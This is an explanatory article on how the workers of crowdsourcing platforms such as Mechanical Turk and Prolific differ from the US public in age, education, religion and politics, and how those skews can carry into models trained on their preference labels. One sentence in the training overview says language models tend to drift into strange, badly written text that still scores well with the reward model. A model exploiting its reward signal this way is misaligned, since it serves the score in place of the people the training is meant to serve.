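# Demographic and political skews of crowdsourcing platforms used for preference labeling

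## Preference labeling and the platforms that supply its workers

Preference labeling means paying people to compare the outputs of an AI model, so that developers can train the model toward the outputs people choose. Developers have bought much of this work through crowdsourcing platforms, websites where customers post tasks and registered workers do them for pay. Survey researchers recruit on the same kind of platform because it is quick and cheap, and they have measured how the workers differ from national populations in age, education, income, religion and politics. How far these differences carry over into a trained model depends on who did the labeling, what they compared, and whether people of different backgrounds choose differently.

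### From one choice to a trained model

In a preference comparison, a paid worker called a labeler reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks one. Suppose the prompt asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage. Both responses are accurate and well written, but one opens with the gains to low-paid workers and the other with the costs to small employers. The labeler's politics could affect which one they pick. Most prompts are less political, and the labeler's politics should hardly matter when the task is to fix a spreadsheet formula.

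Developers need many comparisons, because one is almost useless by itself. OpenAI researchers used about 65,000 to train a summarizing model in 2020, and Meta collected more than a million for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that the response the labeler chose gets the higher number in as many pairs as possible. (The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a labeler would choose the first response.) The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. Developers build it because people are far too slow and expensive to judge every response a language model writes during training.

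The language model then writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This repeats many times. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without one the language model tends to drift into strange, badly written text that still scores well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the labelers' choices still determine which responses become more probable. Standard training also gives every comparison equal weight, whoever made it, so it doesn't correct for one kind of person having made most of them.

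### How the platforms find, check and pay people

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a general marketplace for small jobs such as labeling images, transcribing audio and answering surveys. According to the platform's *FAQs*, applicants gave a name, an email address and a country of residence, and Amazon reviewed the request within three business days. Applicants then had to complete a tax interview and pass an automated identity check, with no appeal if they failed. Amazon did not vet the quality of anyone's work. The platform's *Participation Agreement* required workers to be adults with one account each, and disclaimed responsibility for screening either workers or "requesters", the customers who posted tasks.

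Once admitted, workers chose from a list of tasks they qualified for. After they submitted one, the site offered them another of the same kind. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject the work and did not pay for rejected work. A typical task paid a few cents. Workers in the United States could transfer their earnings to a bank account. Many workers elsewhere could receive only Amazon gift cards, which presumably made the work less attractive to anyone who could not easily spend them.

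Requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk could reserve a task for workers with a "Masters" qualification, which the platform granted to those its statistical models ranked highest on approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of work. Requesters could also select workers by personal traits, which were based on workers' own answers to profile questions. A worker could change a recorded trait by answering differently the next time Amazon published the questions.

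Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026. The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services through which companies ordered data labels and human review, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* lists an outside vendor or the customer's private workforce as the other sources of labor in Ground Truth.

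Amazon named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), which listed Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as newer suppliers. In In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, named Outlier, Appen and Telus as other competitors. Prolific was already offering first-time researchers a £50 coupon in June (Osbourne, 2026, *What's New*), and William & Mary's notice *Amazon MTurk Closure* told the university's researchers that they could use Prolific instead. None of these sources measured where the work went.

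Many academic customers had left long before. The survey-technology company CloudResearch used to sell a toolkit for running studies on Mechanical Turk. Its co-chief executive, Robinson, wrote in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit* that thousands of researchers used it daily at its peak, but that the number had since fallen to single digits. Robinson had a commercial interest, since the company was selling the alternative, but a company has little reason to understate the use of its first product.

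Prolific, founded in 2014, controls entry much more tightly. It finds people mainly through word of mouth and social media, though in its early years it also handed out flyers on university campuses and paid participants to refer friends. People who sign up join a waitlist. Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* explains that the company sends invitations based on the demographic groups and expertise researchers currently want, not in order of sign-up, so the wait can be hours or months. Those invited must provide a photo ID, a mobile number and a PayPal account, all from their country of residence. Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide* states that the company checks the ID against the date of birth, country and gender given at sign-up, and permanently bans anyone whose details do not match. Prolific relies on participants' own reports for education, income, religion and politics,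 which IDs do not show.

A study without filters is open to all Prolific participants, and places go to whoever takes them first. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* warns that the company cannot guarantee the demographics of those who answer such a study. People who have recently done a great many studies may temporarily get fewer invitations. Prolific also had a stronger tool for balancing experienced participants against newer ones, but had disabled it by November 2025. The requester sets the pay, subject to a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least £9 or $12.

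CloudResearch launched the platform Connect in July 2022 and recruits its participants separately from Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), a page addressed to Mechanical Turk's stranded customers, lists comparing two AI answers side by side among the tasks a customer can run. The company says it screens every participant in every study with behavioral checks, device fingerprinting and detection of AI-written text, and that it holds hundreds of profile attributes that customers can use to filter participants or set targets. Customers set the pay, subject to a minimum. They also rate participants, who in turn rate their studies.

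Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers. A client advertises a job, freelancers apply with a profile and work history, and the client interviews applicants and chooses whom to hire, rather than taking whoever signs up first. The client pays by the hour or a fixed price. A developer that hires labelers this way will typically end up with a small group who stay for weeks or months. The make-up of that group depends mostly on the developer's own choices, including any test it sets applicants, so figures for Upwork's freelancers as a whole are weak evidence about the labelers a given developer hired there.

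### Comparing a pool with a population

All of these platforms yield opt-in samples, meaning that participants volunteered and nobody can calculate any given member of the public's chance of being included. For a probability sample, the researcher draws at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a master list of addresses or phone numbers, so each person's chance of selection is known. Many of those selected refuse, and refusal is not random either, but the researcher at least knows whom the survey missed, and people cannot get in by looking for paid surveys.

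Quotas and weighting are two common ways to correct an unrepresentative sample. With quotas, researchers close the study to a group during recruitment once enough of its members have answered. Weighting adjusts how much each person's answers count after they are collected. If 60 percent of a sample hold a degree but only 35 percent of the population do, each graduate counts as 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58 of a person, and each non-graduate as 0.65/0.40, or about 1.63. Surveys often use both methods. Nationscape, a large American political survey, took opt-in respondents from a commercial supplier under quotas on age, gender, race, region, income and education. Its researchers then weighted the answers to census targets by raking, which means adjusting to one trait after another, repeatedly, until all the totals match at once (Voter Study Group, 2021).

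Neither correction accounts for traits it does not use. If the non-graduates on a platform are younger and more online than other non-graduates, counting each of them 1.63 times gives more influence to an unusual group. Pew Research Center (2023) examined this problem by comparing six samples. It imposed the same quotas on three opt-in samples: one from a marketplace that pools many panels, one from a single panel and one a blend. It then weighted all six samples the same way, so that a difference in weighting could not explain a difference in results.

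Prolific's "representative samples" are quota samples of this kind, available only for the United States and the United Kingdom. The standard version crosses five age brackets with two sexes and five ethnic groups, making 50 subgroups, and a political version for the United States replaces ethnicity with party. Neither covers education or income, and Prolific cautions that everyone in them is still a Prolific user. The oldest bracket is 55 and over, so people in their late fifties can fill it entirely. If places stay empty for 48 hours, the researcher may drop their age limits. The "accuracy" figure that Prolific teaches researchers to calculate is the share of quota requirements met, not how closely the sample matches the population. A greater obstacle for preference labeling is that these samples cannot be combined with most other filters, so a developer who wants a balanced sample of Americans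 who have all labeled well before has to build it by hand.

Researchers measure how far a worker pool departs from the public by comparing it with a benchmark survey, a high-quality national survey or census. Three American ones are used often. The American Community Survey is the standard for age, education and income. The Census Bureau sends it to millions of addresses every year, and recipients are legally required to answer, but it has no questions on religion or party. For politics, researchers use the American National Election Studies, which academics have run since 1948, interviewing a probability sample of citizens around presidential elections. Pew's American Trends Panel is a standing group of adults, recruited at random and mostly by mail, who answer questions online several times a year about politics, religion and other topics. The last two are themselves samples and have their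 own errors, so a gap of a point or two between a platform and either of them means little.

A skew is the difference between a group's share of a pool and its share of a stated population, so its size depends on the population used for comparison. The usual choice is US adults, because the benchmark surveys cover them. This may well be the wrong choice for a chatbot with users in many countries, because a set of labelers that matched the US census on every measure would still include nobody living in India or Brazil.

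### Where a skew can enter

One group's share can grow relative to another's at four points between the general public and a finished set of comparisons. A survey taken at one point may provide little information about the mix of people at the next.

Entry rules prevent some people from registering. For example, Prolific requires a PayPal account. But personal circumstances probably have more influence on who signs up. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls turning to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after an illness made it necessary to work from home, and says the work was marketed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities.

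Far fewer people are active on crowdsourcing platforms than have registered. Amazon's documentation put Mechanical Turk at more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many still used it. Only active workers can take a task, and who is active changes with the pay and the time of day.

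A developer may then filter a platform's workers, admitting only residents of one country, people with high approval rates, or those who pass a test of judgment. Each of these filters can change the mix of ages and education levels, even though none selects for them directly. A test that rewards agreement with the developer's own staff could also shift the mix of opinions.

Finally, the political skew of the labels depends on how the work is divided among labelers, which a head count doesn't show. Suppose 100 labelers are evenly split between liberals and conservatives, but the ten busiest make 60 percent of the comparisons and the other 90 share the rest equally. If eight of the ten busiest are liberal, liberals make two thirds of all the comparisons. Mechanical Turk made this sort of concentration easy by following each finished task with an offer of another like it.

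## Mechanical Turk workers measured against national surveys

Researchers have compared Mechanical Turk's American workers with the general public more often than those of any other platform. In June 2013, Levay, Freese and Druckman put questions from the 2012 American National Election Study to about 2,000 workers. *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples* (2016) compares their answers with those of 3,860 people who had taken the election study on the web. Both groups answered on a screen, so an interviewer's presence can't explain the differences between them. The workers' mean age was 31.6, against 47.4 in the election study, and 58.4 percent of the workers called themselves liberal, against 27.8 percent.

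The paper gives different figures for some party shares in its text and tables, so its ideology figures are safer to use. Workers' votes showed the same lean. In a survey of workers on election day in 2012, 73 percent backed Barack Obama and 15 percent Mitt Romney, while Obama won the national vote by about 51 percent to 47.

These comparisons cover only American workers. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010) reported that about half of the platform's workers were in the United States and 40 percent were in India, so a requester who did not filter by country could have recruited many workers from both.

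### Age, education, income and race

Mechanical Turk workers were already young in early 2010. *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, 2012) reports a ten-minute survey of 551 workers, who were paid 50 cents each. The survey was open only to adults in the United States with approval rates of at least 95 percent. Their mean age was 32.3, compared with 46.6 in the 2008 election study. Half had never married, about twice the national share, and just over half rented their homes, compared with about a third of the public.

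Berinsky and colleagues still recommended the platform because they were comparing it with the convenience samples common in political science. In five and a half years of three leading journals in the field, they found 44 articles reporting experiments with only American subjects. More than half of these used convenience samples, such as students or people stopped near a campus. Mechanical Turk looks diverse next to a class of twenty-year-olds, but that comparison is less reassuring for a developer whose model will serve the general public.

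In a later health study, *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors*, Walters, Christakis and Wright (2018) recruited 984 workers in early 2016 and asked them questions from two federal health surveys. Of the workers, 86 percent were under 50, against 55 percent of the public. The study also reported a gap of almost 20 years in mean age, which is probably too large. Its national mean of 55.5 presumably comes from unweighted data, since its weighted age brackets imply a mean in the high forties and a gap of about 12 years.

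*Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest set of demographic, political and religious figures. The researchers recruited 474 American workers with approval rates of at least 95 percent and at least 100 completed tasks, and 782 Americans through Prime Panels, a service that combines many commercial survey panels. They used an American National Election Study sample as the benchmark. All recruits first answered four questions asking for a synonym of a common word, and the main comparison includes only the 446 workers who got all four right. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sold Prime Panels, so they had a commercial interest in finding Mechanical Turk unrepresentative. But their worker sample was 56.2 percent liberal, very close to the share found by Levay, Freese and Druckman, who had no such interest, so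 the conflict probably had little effect on the Mechanical Turk figures.

Only 4.3 percent of these workers, about 19 people, were 60 or older, compared with 32.6 percent of the election-study sample. Any claim about how older workers on the platform think therefore rests on very little evidence. Weighting can't do much to fix this, because each of the 19 would have to count as more than seven people.

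Education was just as skewed. In the sample of Chandler and colleagues, 64.8 percent of workers held a college degree, against 27 percent in the election study. Walters and colleagues found that 49.9 percent of workers held one, against 25.8 percent of the public. Only 15 percent of their workers had stopped at high school or earlier, compared with 43 percent of the public. Workers in 2010 averaged 14.9 years of schooling, against 13.5 nationally. The election study's 2008–2009 internet panel, recruited by dialing random telephone numbers, also overrepresented educated people, with members averaging 16.2 years of schooling before weighting.

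Income is harder to compare because far more people decline the question in national surveys than on Mechanical Turk. Walters and colleagues concluded that workers had lower socioeconomic status than the public, and in the raw figures 41 percent of workers earned under $35,000, compared with 36 percent of Americans in general. But about 14 percent of the national sample gave no usable answer, compared with 2 percent of the workers. Excluding those people, the share under $35,000 is about 42 percent in both groups. The main difference is at the top, where about 19 percent of workers reported $75,000 or more, compared with 30 percent of the public. Later figures from Chandler and colleagues no longer showed that gap. About half of the workers reported between $40,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly 40 percent of those in the election study who gave an income. One would expect roughly this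 pattern, with many graduates earning middle incomes, among people early in their careers.

Most workers also had other jobs. In 2016, 78 percent said they were employed, compared with 49 percent of the national sample, even though the researchers released their survey at 2 p.m. Eastern time to catch people during the working day. The national sample includes many retired people, so age also explains part of this gap.

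Black and Hispanic Americans were underrepresented on the platform in all three studies. In 2010, Black workers made up 4.4 percent of the sample, compared with 12 percent nationally. In the sample of Chandler and colleagues, they made up 9.4 percent, much closer to the national share, but Hispanic workers made up only 7.9 percent, compared with 17.8 percent nationally. Asian Americans were overrepresented.

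### Religion

The religious skew is about as large as the political one. Chandler and colleagues found that 39.2 percent of workers called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with 13.4 percent of respondents in the election study. Christians made up 46.2 percent of workers and 58.9 percent of election study respondents, while born-again Christians made up 19 percent and 29.4 percent. *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers* compared five separate worker samples with the 2012 General Social Survey, a national survey of American attitudes, and found that workers were less religious in all five. A single odd sample or oddly worded invitation is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

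In the sample from Chandler and colleagues, 58.5 percent of Mechanical Turk workers said they believed in God, and nearly a quarter prayed at least once a day. Only a fifth called themselves atheists, although the paper describes the platform in passing as largely atheist. Labelers drawn from this pool would have included many believers but relatively few very devout people. Religion was the center of life for 7.8 percent of workers and very important to another 16.6 percent, compared with 10.7 and 31.7 percent of the Prime Panels members who passed the word test.

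Studies disagree about whether Catholics are underrepresented on Mechanical Turk. *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers* reports too few Catholics and evangelical Protestants. Berinsky and colleagues found a clear shortage of Protestants but almost the same share of Catholics as in the election study, 16.5 percent against 17.5. They also found that the size of the skew toward people with no religion depends on the benchmark. These people made up 41.8 percent of workers, compared with 26.9 percent of the face-to-face election study and 13.1 percent of the internet panel, a difference of about 15 or 29 points.

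### Ideology and opinions on issues

Mechanical Turk workers lean liberal, but they are not more liberal than the public on every question. In the 2010 survey, Berinsky and colleagues asked workers about six policies. On gay marriage, 15.6 percent of workers favored a constitutional ban, compared with 30.7 percent of the internet panel. But workers and panel members differed by only a few points on raising taxes, whether for people with incomes above or below $200,000. Support for universal health care was also similar, at 47.8 percent among workers and 51 percent in the face-to-face election study.

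The workers were less liberal than the public on two questions. A prescription drug benefit for the elderly was supported by 63.5 percent of workers, compared with 80.1 percent of the public, and a path to citizenship for illegal immigrants by 38.1 percent, compared with 49.1 percent. The researchers suggested that the workers' youth might explain the first result. Timing might also explain it, because the benchmark interviews took place in 2008 and the workers answered in February and March 2010, when Congress was fighting over President Obama's health care bill. Given these two results, a developer could not safely infer the workers' views on a given policy from their average ideology. When workers compare two answers about pensions or elderly care, their preferences might reflect their age more than their politics.

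In 2010, workers differed less from the public in party than in ideology. On a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, workers averaged 3.48 and the public 3.70. On the matching scale from liberal to conservative, workers averaged 3.39 and the public 4.24. The party difference was clear in the later survey by Chandler and colleagues, where 44.2 percent of workers were Democrats and 19.7 percent Republicans, compared with 33 and 29 percent in the election study. They also tested groups of questions jointly, and found that workers took less conservative policy positions and expressed less prejudice toward minorities than the election-study sample. Joint tests show that a difference exists but don't measure its size on any one question.

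Workers knew somewhat more about politics than the internet panel's members. On average, they answered 71 percent of six factual questions correctly, against 64 percent for the panel. To check whether workers were looking up answers, Berinsky and colleagues added two very hard questions with four possible answers each, one of them about Woodrow Wilson's vice president. About a quarter of the workers got that one right, as they would by guessing, so few can have looked it up. The researchers suspected that the task's title, a survey of "Public Affairs and National Conditions", had drawn in people who follow the news. The wording of a labeling job could attract a particular kind of person in the same way.

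In another sample, from 2011, workers scored higher than the public on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The difference was modest (0.625 against 0.559 on a scale from zero to one), but it could plausibly affect whether a labeler prefers a short answer or a long, detailed one. Censuses don't record this trait, so a developer could not correct for it by the usual method of weighting to census figures.

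### Which skews lasted

The table compares three of these surveys. The 2010 column comes from Berinsky and colleagues, the 2016 column from Walters and colleagues, and the last from Chandler and colleagues. Each cell gives the workers' figure first, then the national one. The ideology averages in the last column are calculated from the published shares, and the income figures in the last two columns exclude people who gave no income.

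| Trait | 2010 | 2016 | Published 2019 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 32.3 / 46.6 | 35.6 / about 48 | 36.5 / 49.6 | Always younger |
| Education | 14.9 / 13.5 years | 50% / 26% graduates | 65% / 27% graduates | Always more educated |
| Black | 4% / 12% | 6% / 13% | 9% / 13% | Always fewer, gap narrowing |
| Hispanic | 7% / 9% | 5% / 9% | 8% / 18% | Always fewer |
| No religion (2010); atheist or agnostic (2019) | 42% / 27% | – | 39% / 13% | Always less religious |
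| Ideology, from 1 (most liberal) to 7 | 3.4 / 4.2 | – | 3.3 / 3.9 | Always more liberal |
| Women | 60% / 55% | 44% / 51% | – | Reversed |
| Household income | $45,000 / $55,000 median | 19% / 30% at $75,000 or more | 22% / 22% at $80,000 or more | Lower, then level |

Age, education, religion and ideology were skewed in the same direction each time they were measured. Walters and colleagues cite an estimate that almost a quarter of workers left and were replaced every three months. If that is roughly right, the 2010 and 2016 results came from mostly different people, and the skew came from the kind of person the platform attracted and kept, not from an unusual group of early users.

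The sex ratio was much less stable. Women were a clear majority of the 2010 sample and a minority of the 2016 one, so any claim that Mechanical Turk workers were mostly women or mostly men should specify the year. The change could reflect a real shift in the pool or the two surveys' different hours, titles and rates of pay.

The measured skew also depends on changes in the national benchmark. Between the survey by Levay, Freese and Druckman and the one by Chandler and colleagues, the liberal share of workers went from 58.4 to 56.2 percent, while the liberal share of the benchmark rose from 27.8 to 36.2 percent. The skew therefore fell from about 31 points to 20, mostly because the benchmark rose. The public may have become more liberal, or researchers may have drawn or questioned the two election-study samples differently. The 20-point figure deserves some caution because, oddly, more respondents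 in the benchmark used by Chandler and colleagues called themselves extremely liberal than simply liberal.

The newest of these surveys appeared seven years before Mechanical Turk closed, so none of them describes the people who worked there in its last years, when language models could do many of the platform's old tasks.

### Recruitment and screening

The Prime Panels results suggest that opt-in internet samples do not always lean this way. Among Prime Panels members who passed the word test, 31.3 percent were liberal and 30.2 percent conservative. Their average on the seven-point ideology scale was 3.9, the same as the election study's. The paper's text calls them more liberal than the election-study sample, but the published shares do not support that. The members who passed were 59.4 percent Christian, almost exactly the benchmark figure, and their mean age was 45.6. Graduates were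 overrepresented, at 52 percent.

Chandler and colleagues attribute the diversity of such panels to customer demand. Market research firms often want very specific groups of people, so panel companies recruit actively and buy access to one another's members to find them. Mechanical Turk had no similar reason to seek out specific groups, such as retired evangelicals.

Prime Panels had a broader reach, but nearly a third of its members failed the four-word attention test, compared with 6 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers. A developer buying preference comparisons would want to exclude people who can't or won't read a question, but doing so with a test like this also changes the makeup of the sample. Of those who failed, 42 percent were born-again Christians, compared with 28.9 percent of those who passed. Those who failed were also less likely to have a degree and more likely to be Black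 or Hispanic. Removing them lowered the born-again share of the whole panel sample from about 33 to 29 percent, and the share without a degree from 51 to 48. The liberal share also fell slightly, from 33 to 31 percent, so the test did not push the sample to the left. Some of those who failed were surely clicking at random, which makes their answers about religion and education unreliable, so the test's real effect could be larger or smaller than these figures.

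Filtering by reputation had less effect. Of the 984 workers in the health survey, 393 held the "Masters" qualification. Walters and colleagues compared them with the rest and found that the only statistically significant difference was in the share of women, which was 48 percent among the Masters and 41 percent among the others. The Masters were paid a dollar each and everyone else 25 cents, so neither the higher pay nor the qualification seems to have attracted a different kind of worker. However, the survey was short and easy, and the researchers noted that harder tasks might separate the two groups.

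### Comparing workers with similar Americans

Young, educated and secular Americans tend to be liberal, so Mechanical Turk's political skew could reflect its skews in age, education and religion. It could also reflect something else about the people who chose to work there. Researchers use regression to distinguish between these explanations.

In outline, they put the workers and the national respondents into one dataset and add a variable *M*, which is 1 for a worker and 0 for anyone else. They then fit an equation like this one:

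*y* = *a* + *b* × *M* + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*₉*x*₉ + error

Here *y* is the answer to some question, such as how often a person attends worship, and the *x* terms are traits such as age and education. Without the *x* terms, *b* is the raw gap between workers and the public. Adding them makes *b* an estimate of the gap between a worker and a national respondent with the same traits.

An invented example shows the effect of adjusting for age. Suppose half of the public is under 40, and 20 percent of people under 40 and 40 percent of older people attend worship weekly, for an overall rate of 30 percent. On the platform, 80 percent of workers are under 40, and 10 percent of the younger workers and 30 percent of the older ones attend weekly, for an overall rate of 14 percent. The raw gap between the public and the platform is 16 points. The gap within each age group is 10 points, so the platform's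 younger age mix accounts for the other 6.

When Levay, Freese and Druckman controlled for about nine traits, most of the gaps between workers and the public shrank, often by a lot. Gaps in views on the death penalty and in attendance at religious services remained. This was mostly good news for experimenters, because a few standard questions could account for much of what made a worker sample unusual.

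The adjusted result is less reassuring for someone buying preference labels, because ideology was one of the nine traits held constant. A person's ideology is largely a summary of their opinions on issues. Controlling for it means comparing liberal workers with liberal Americans and conservative workers with conservative ones, which removes much of the political difference between the two groups. The adjusted figures are good evidence of whether the platform's liberals resemble other liberals, but they don't show that the pool as a whole was politically balanced. Unless a developer weights or selects labelers by ideology, the labels come from the actual mix of people, so the raw gap is the relevant one. A regression that controlled only for age, sex, race and education would avoid this problem and show how much of the lean is associated with those demographics.

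The death penalty and worship results are more informative because workers still differed on those questions from people who shared their ideology and other measured traits. Weighting a worker sample on those traits would therefore not have removed the difference.

The health survey covers subjects further from politics. Walters and colleagues controlled for sex, race, education, income and employment, and analyzed four age groups separately. They report ratios, where 0.5 means that workers were half as likely as similar Americans to have a condition or habit. Workers between 30 and 49 were more than three times as likely to screen positive for depression, while those 50 and over were less likely to, with a ratio of 0.61. Workers were also less likely to have had a flu shot, to smoke or to have asthma, yet less likely to describe their health as very good. The researchers found no overall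 pattern of workers being healthier or sicker than the public.

Some of these results are weaker than they appear. The ratios for all ages combined are not adjusted for age, which matters because the sample is so young. For flu shots the combined ratio is 0.51, but it is between 0.63 and 0.65 in each group over 30. The paper also gives confidence intervals as narrow as 0.51 to 0.52, which is too narrow for a sample of 984 workers. If 30 percent of them had been vaccinated, chance alone could move that share by about a tenth of its value in either direction. The small gap in exercise, a ratio of 0.96, may therefore be due to chance. The benchmark for most questions was a 2014 telephone survey, and people may have described their habits differently to an interviewer than workers did on a web form. The differences in vaccination and depression are large enough to hold up despite most of these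 problems. They support the researchers' main conclusion that matching a worker sample to the country on demographics would not make it match on health.

Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner (2015) tested the criticism that Mechanical Turk workers are too unusual for the platform's liberals and conservatives to stand in for those elsewhere. They compared a large sample of workers with two national samples, one interviewed face to face and one online. The same personality traits and values divided liberals from conservatives in all three, with only small differences in strength. However, the platform's liberals held more typically liberal values and attitudes than liberals in the national samples did.

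In preference data, weighting liberals to their national share would therefore remove most of the political skew but not all of it. Suppose that nationally 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else would choose the first of two responses, while on the platform 80 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else would choose it. Liberals are 28 percent of the public, so the national figure is about 48 percent. A pool that is 58 percent liberal would give 63 percent. Weighting the pool's liberals down to 28 percent would give 51 percent, which is still about 3 points too high.

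## Prolific, Upwork and the other platforms now in use

Most of the evidence on the platforms still in use after Mechanical Turk concerns Prolific. Its American participants are more educated, more liberal and less religious than the public, much as Mechanical Turk's workers were. Prolific's quotas make samples roughly match the public on age and sex, but most other differences remain. There is less evidence on CloudResearch's Connect, and the large comparisons of platforms don't include Upwork.

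### Prolific without its quotas

The mix of people on Prolific can change quickly. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that a blogger whose audience was mostly young women promoted the site as a way to make money in July 2021, and the influx distorted the pool's demographics. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) reported in *Replication* that the US pool had more than twice as many women as men early in 2022. They recruited 800 Americans on Prolific with a quota only for gender. Of these participants, 45 percent were under 30, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 11 percent were 50 or over, compared with 46 percent of the public. Their Mechanical Turk sample from the same month had half as many people under 30.

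Black and Hispanic Americans remain underrepresented even when studies select experienced participants. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) used two Prolific samples of US nationals who had completed at least 100 studies with an approval rate of at least 95 percent, requirements similar to those a company buying labels might set. In these samples, 7 or 8 percent were Hispanic, compared with 18 percent in the census, and 7 percent were Black, compared with 13 percent. Asian Americans made up 10 percent of one sample and 14 percent of the other, around twice their national share.

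Prolific also overrepresents liberals. Hallin, Västfjäll and Andersson (2022), in *Religious affiliation seldom seems to influence hiring or competence ratings*, described the surplus as large and recruited equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives to compensate. Cohen and colleagues measured the skew in spring 2021, a few months before the blogger's promotion. They recruited 202 people on Prolific and 175 on Mechanical Turk, spread both samples across adult ages, and compared them with the 2020 American National Election Study. At age 48, and with education held constant, participants on both platforms were more liberal and more Democratic than the public. The researchers found no political difference between the two platforms, but samples this small could easily have missed a gap of a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

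Evidence from other countries is weaker. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) surveyed German residents on Prolific and warned that such respondents were likely to be young, left-leaning and highly educated, but did not measure this. It invited 6,032 eligible people, and 1,260 started the survey. A developer who wanted German labelers with good approval rates would therefore have had only a few thousand people to choose from.

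### The 2024 comparison with Ipsos

The Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys Americans about the moral status of AI, has published the fullest demographic figures for Prolific. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked two groups of American adults the same questions in November and December 2024. They recruited 1,510 people through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Another 1,099 came from Ipsos and other commercial panels, with targets for age, sex, region, race, education and income.

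In the Prolific sample, 51 percent held at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 percent of the Ipsos sample. (The census shares printed beside them add up to only 78 percent, but scaled to 100 they imply about 32 percent for the public.) On a scale from 1 for very liberal to 5 for very conservative, the Prolific sample averaged 2.83 and the Ipsos sample 3.14, a difference of about 8 percent of the scale's length. The difference was about 10 percent when Chandler and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk with the election study. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Prolific's liberal lean seems to have been nearly as large as Mechanical Turk's, even with quotas on age and ethnicity.

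The religious gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples is a little smaller than reported. Pauketat and colleagues report that 36 percent of the Prolific sample and 22 percent of the Ipsos sample were atheists, agnostics or people with no religion. But they counted only answers given by more than 5 percent of a sample. Atheists made up 10 percent of the Prolific sample but did not pass the threshold in the Ipsos sample, so the 22 percent excludes them. Including them could raise the Ipsos figure to as much as 27 percent, which would reduce the gap from 14 points to 9. Protestants made up 32 percent of each sample. Catholics made up 19 percent of the Prolific sample and 28 percent of the Ipsos sample, and Prolific's shortage of Hispanic participants may be part of the reason.

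The income figures are probably not comparable. Only 6 percent of Prolific participants reported $100,000 or more, compared with 47 percent of the Ipsos sample and 39 percent in the census. A group with so many graduates should include more people from high-income households. The census median is a little over $75,000, which fits household income and is far too high for individuals, while the Prolific median is around $45,000, which looks more like personal income. The researchers conclude that the Prolific sample had lower incomes than the public, but they don't define income, and comparing personal with household income could produce the same pattern.

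Prolific participants reported much more experience with AI than Ipsos participants did. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the Ipsos sample, and 31 percent worked with AI, compared with 19 percent. This might matter more for preference labeling than for an ordinary survey, because people who use chatbots a lot may have settled preferences about the length and layout of answers. Some of the responses are hard to take literally, though. Nearly a third of the Prolific sample said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI.

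The two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the survey's items, though with samples this large, a gap of about 4 points on a yes-or-no question is enough to be statistically significant. Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. On Prolific, 57 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the Ipsos sample. The researchers weighted the Ipsos answers on six traits but the Prolific answers on only age, sex and race, so some of these differences could come from the surplus of graduates on Prolific.

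A bigger problem is that the Ipsos sample also consisted of volunteers. Its quotas made it match the census, but nobody knows how well it matches the public on other traits, and Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives some reason to doubt that the match is close. A researcher on Prolific's staff, responding to the comparison, also discussed the possibility that different online samples each have their own biases. The results are good evidence that Prolific and a commercial panel give different answers about AI, but much weaker evidence about which is closer to the public.

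### What the quotas leave free

Prolific's standard representative sample uses the ethnic categories of Britain's Office for National Statistics: White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other. Hispanic Americans have no category of their own, so a sample can fill every quota and still include very few of them. In the 2024 sample, 14 percent of participants were Black, compared with 12 percent in the census, but only 8 percent were Hispanic, compared with 19 percent in the census.

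The quotas researchers have tried have hardly changed the education levels of their samples. The table gives the share of graduates in five American samples from Prolific.

| Sample | Traits the researchers balanced | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2022 | Gender | 52% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2022 | Age, sex, ethnicity | 53% |
| Hallin and colleagues, published 2022 | Ideology | 54% |
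| Pauketat and colleagues, 2024 | Age, sex, ethnicity | 51% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2021 | Age | 62% |

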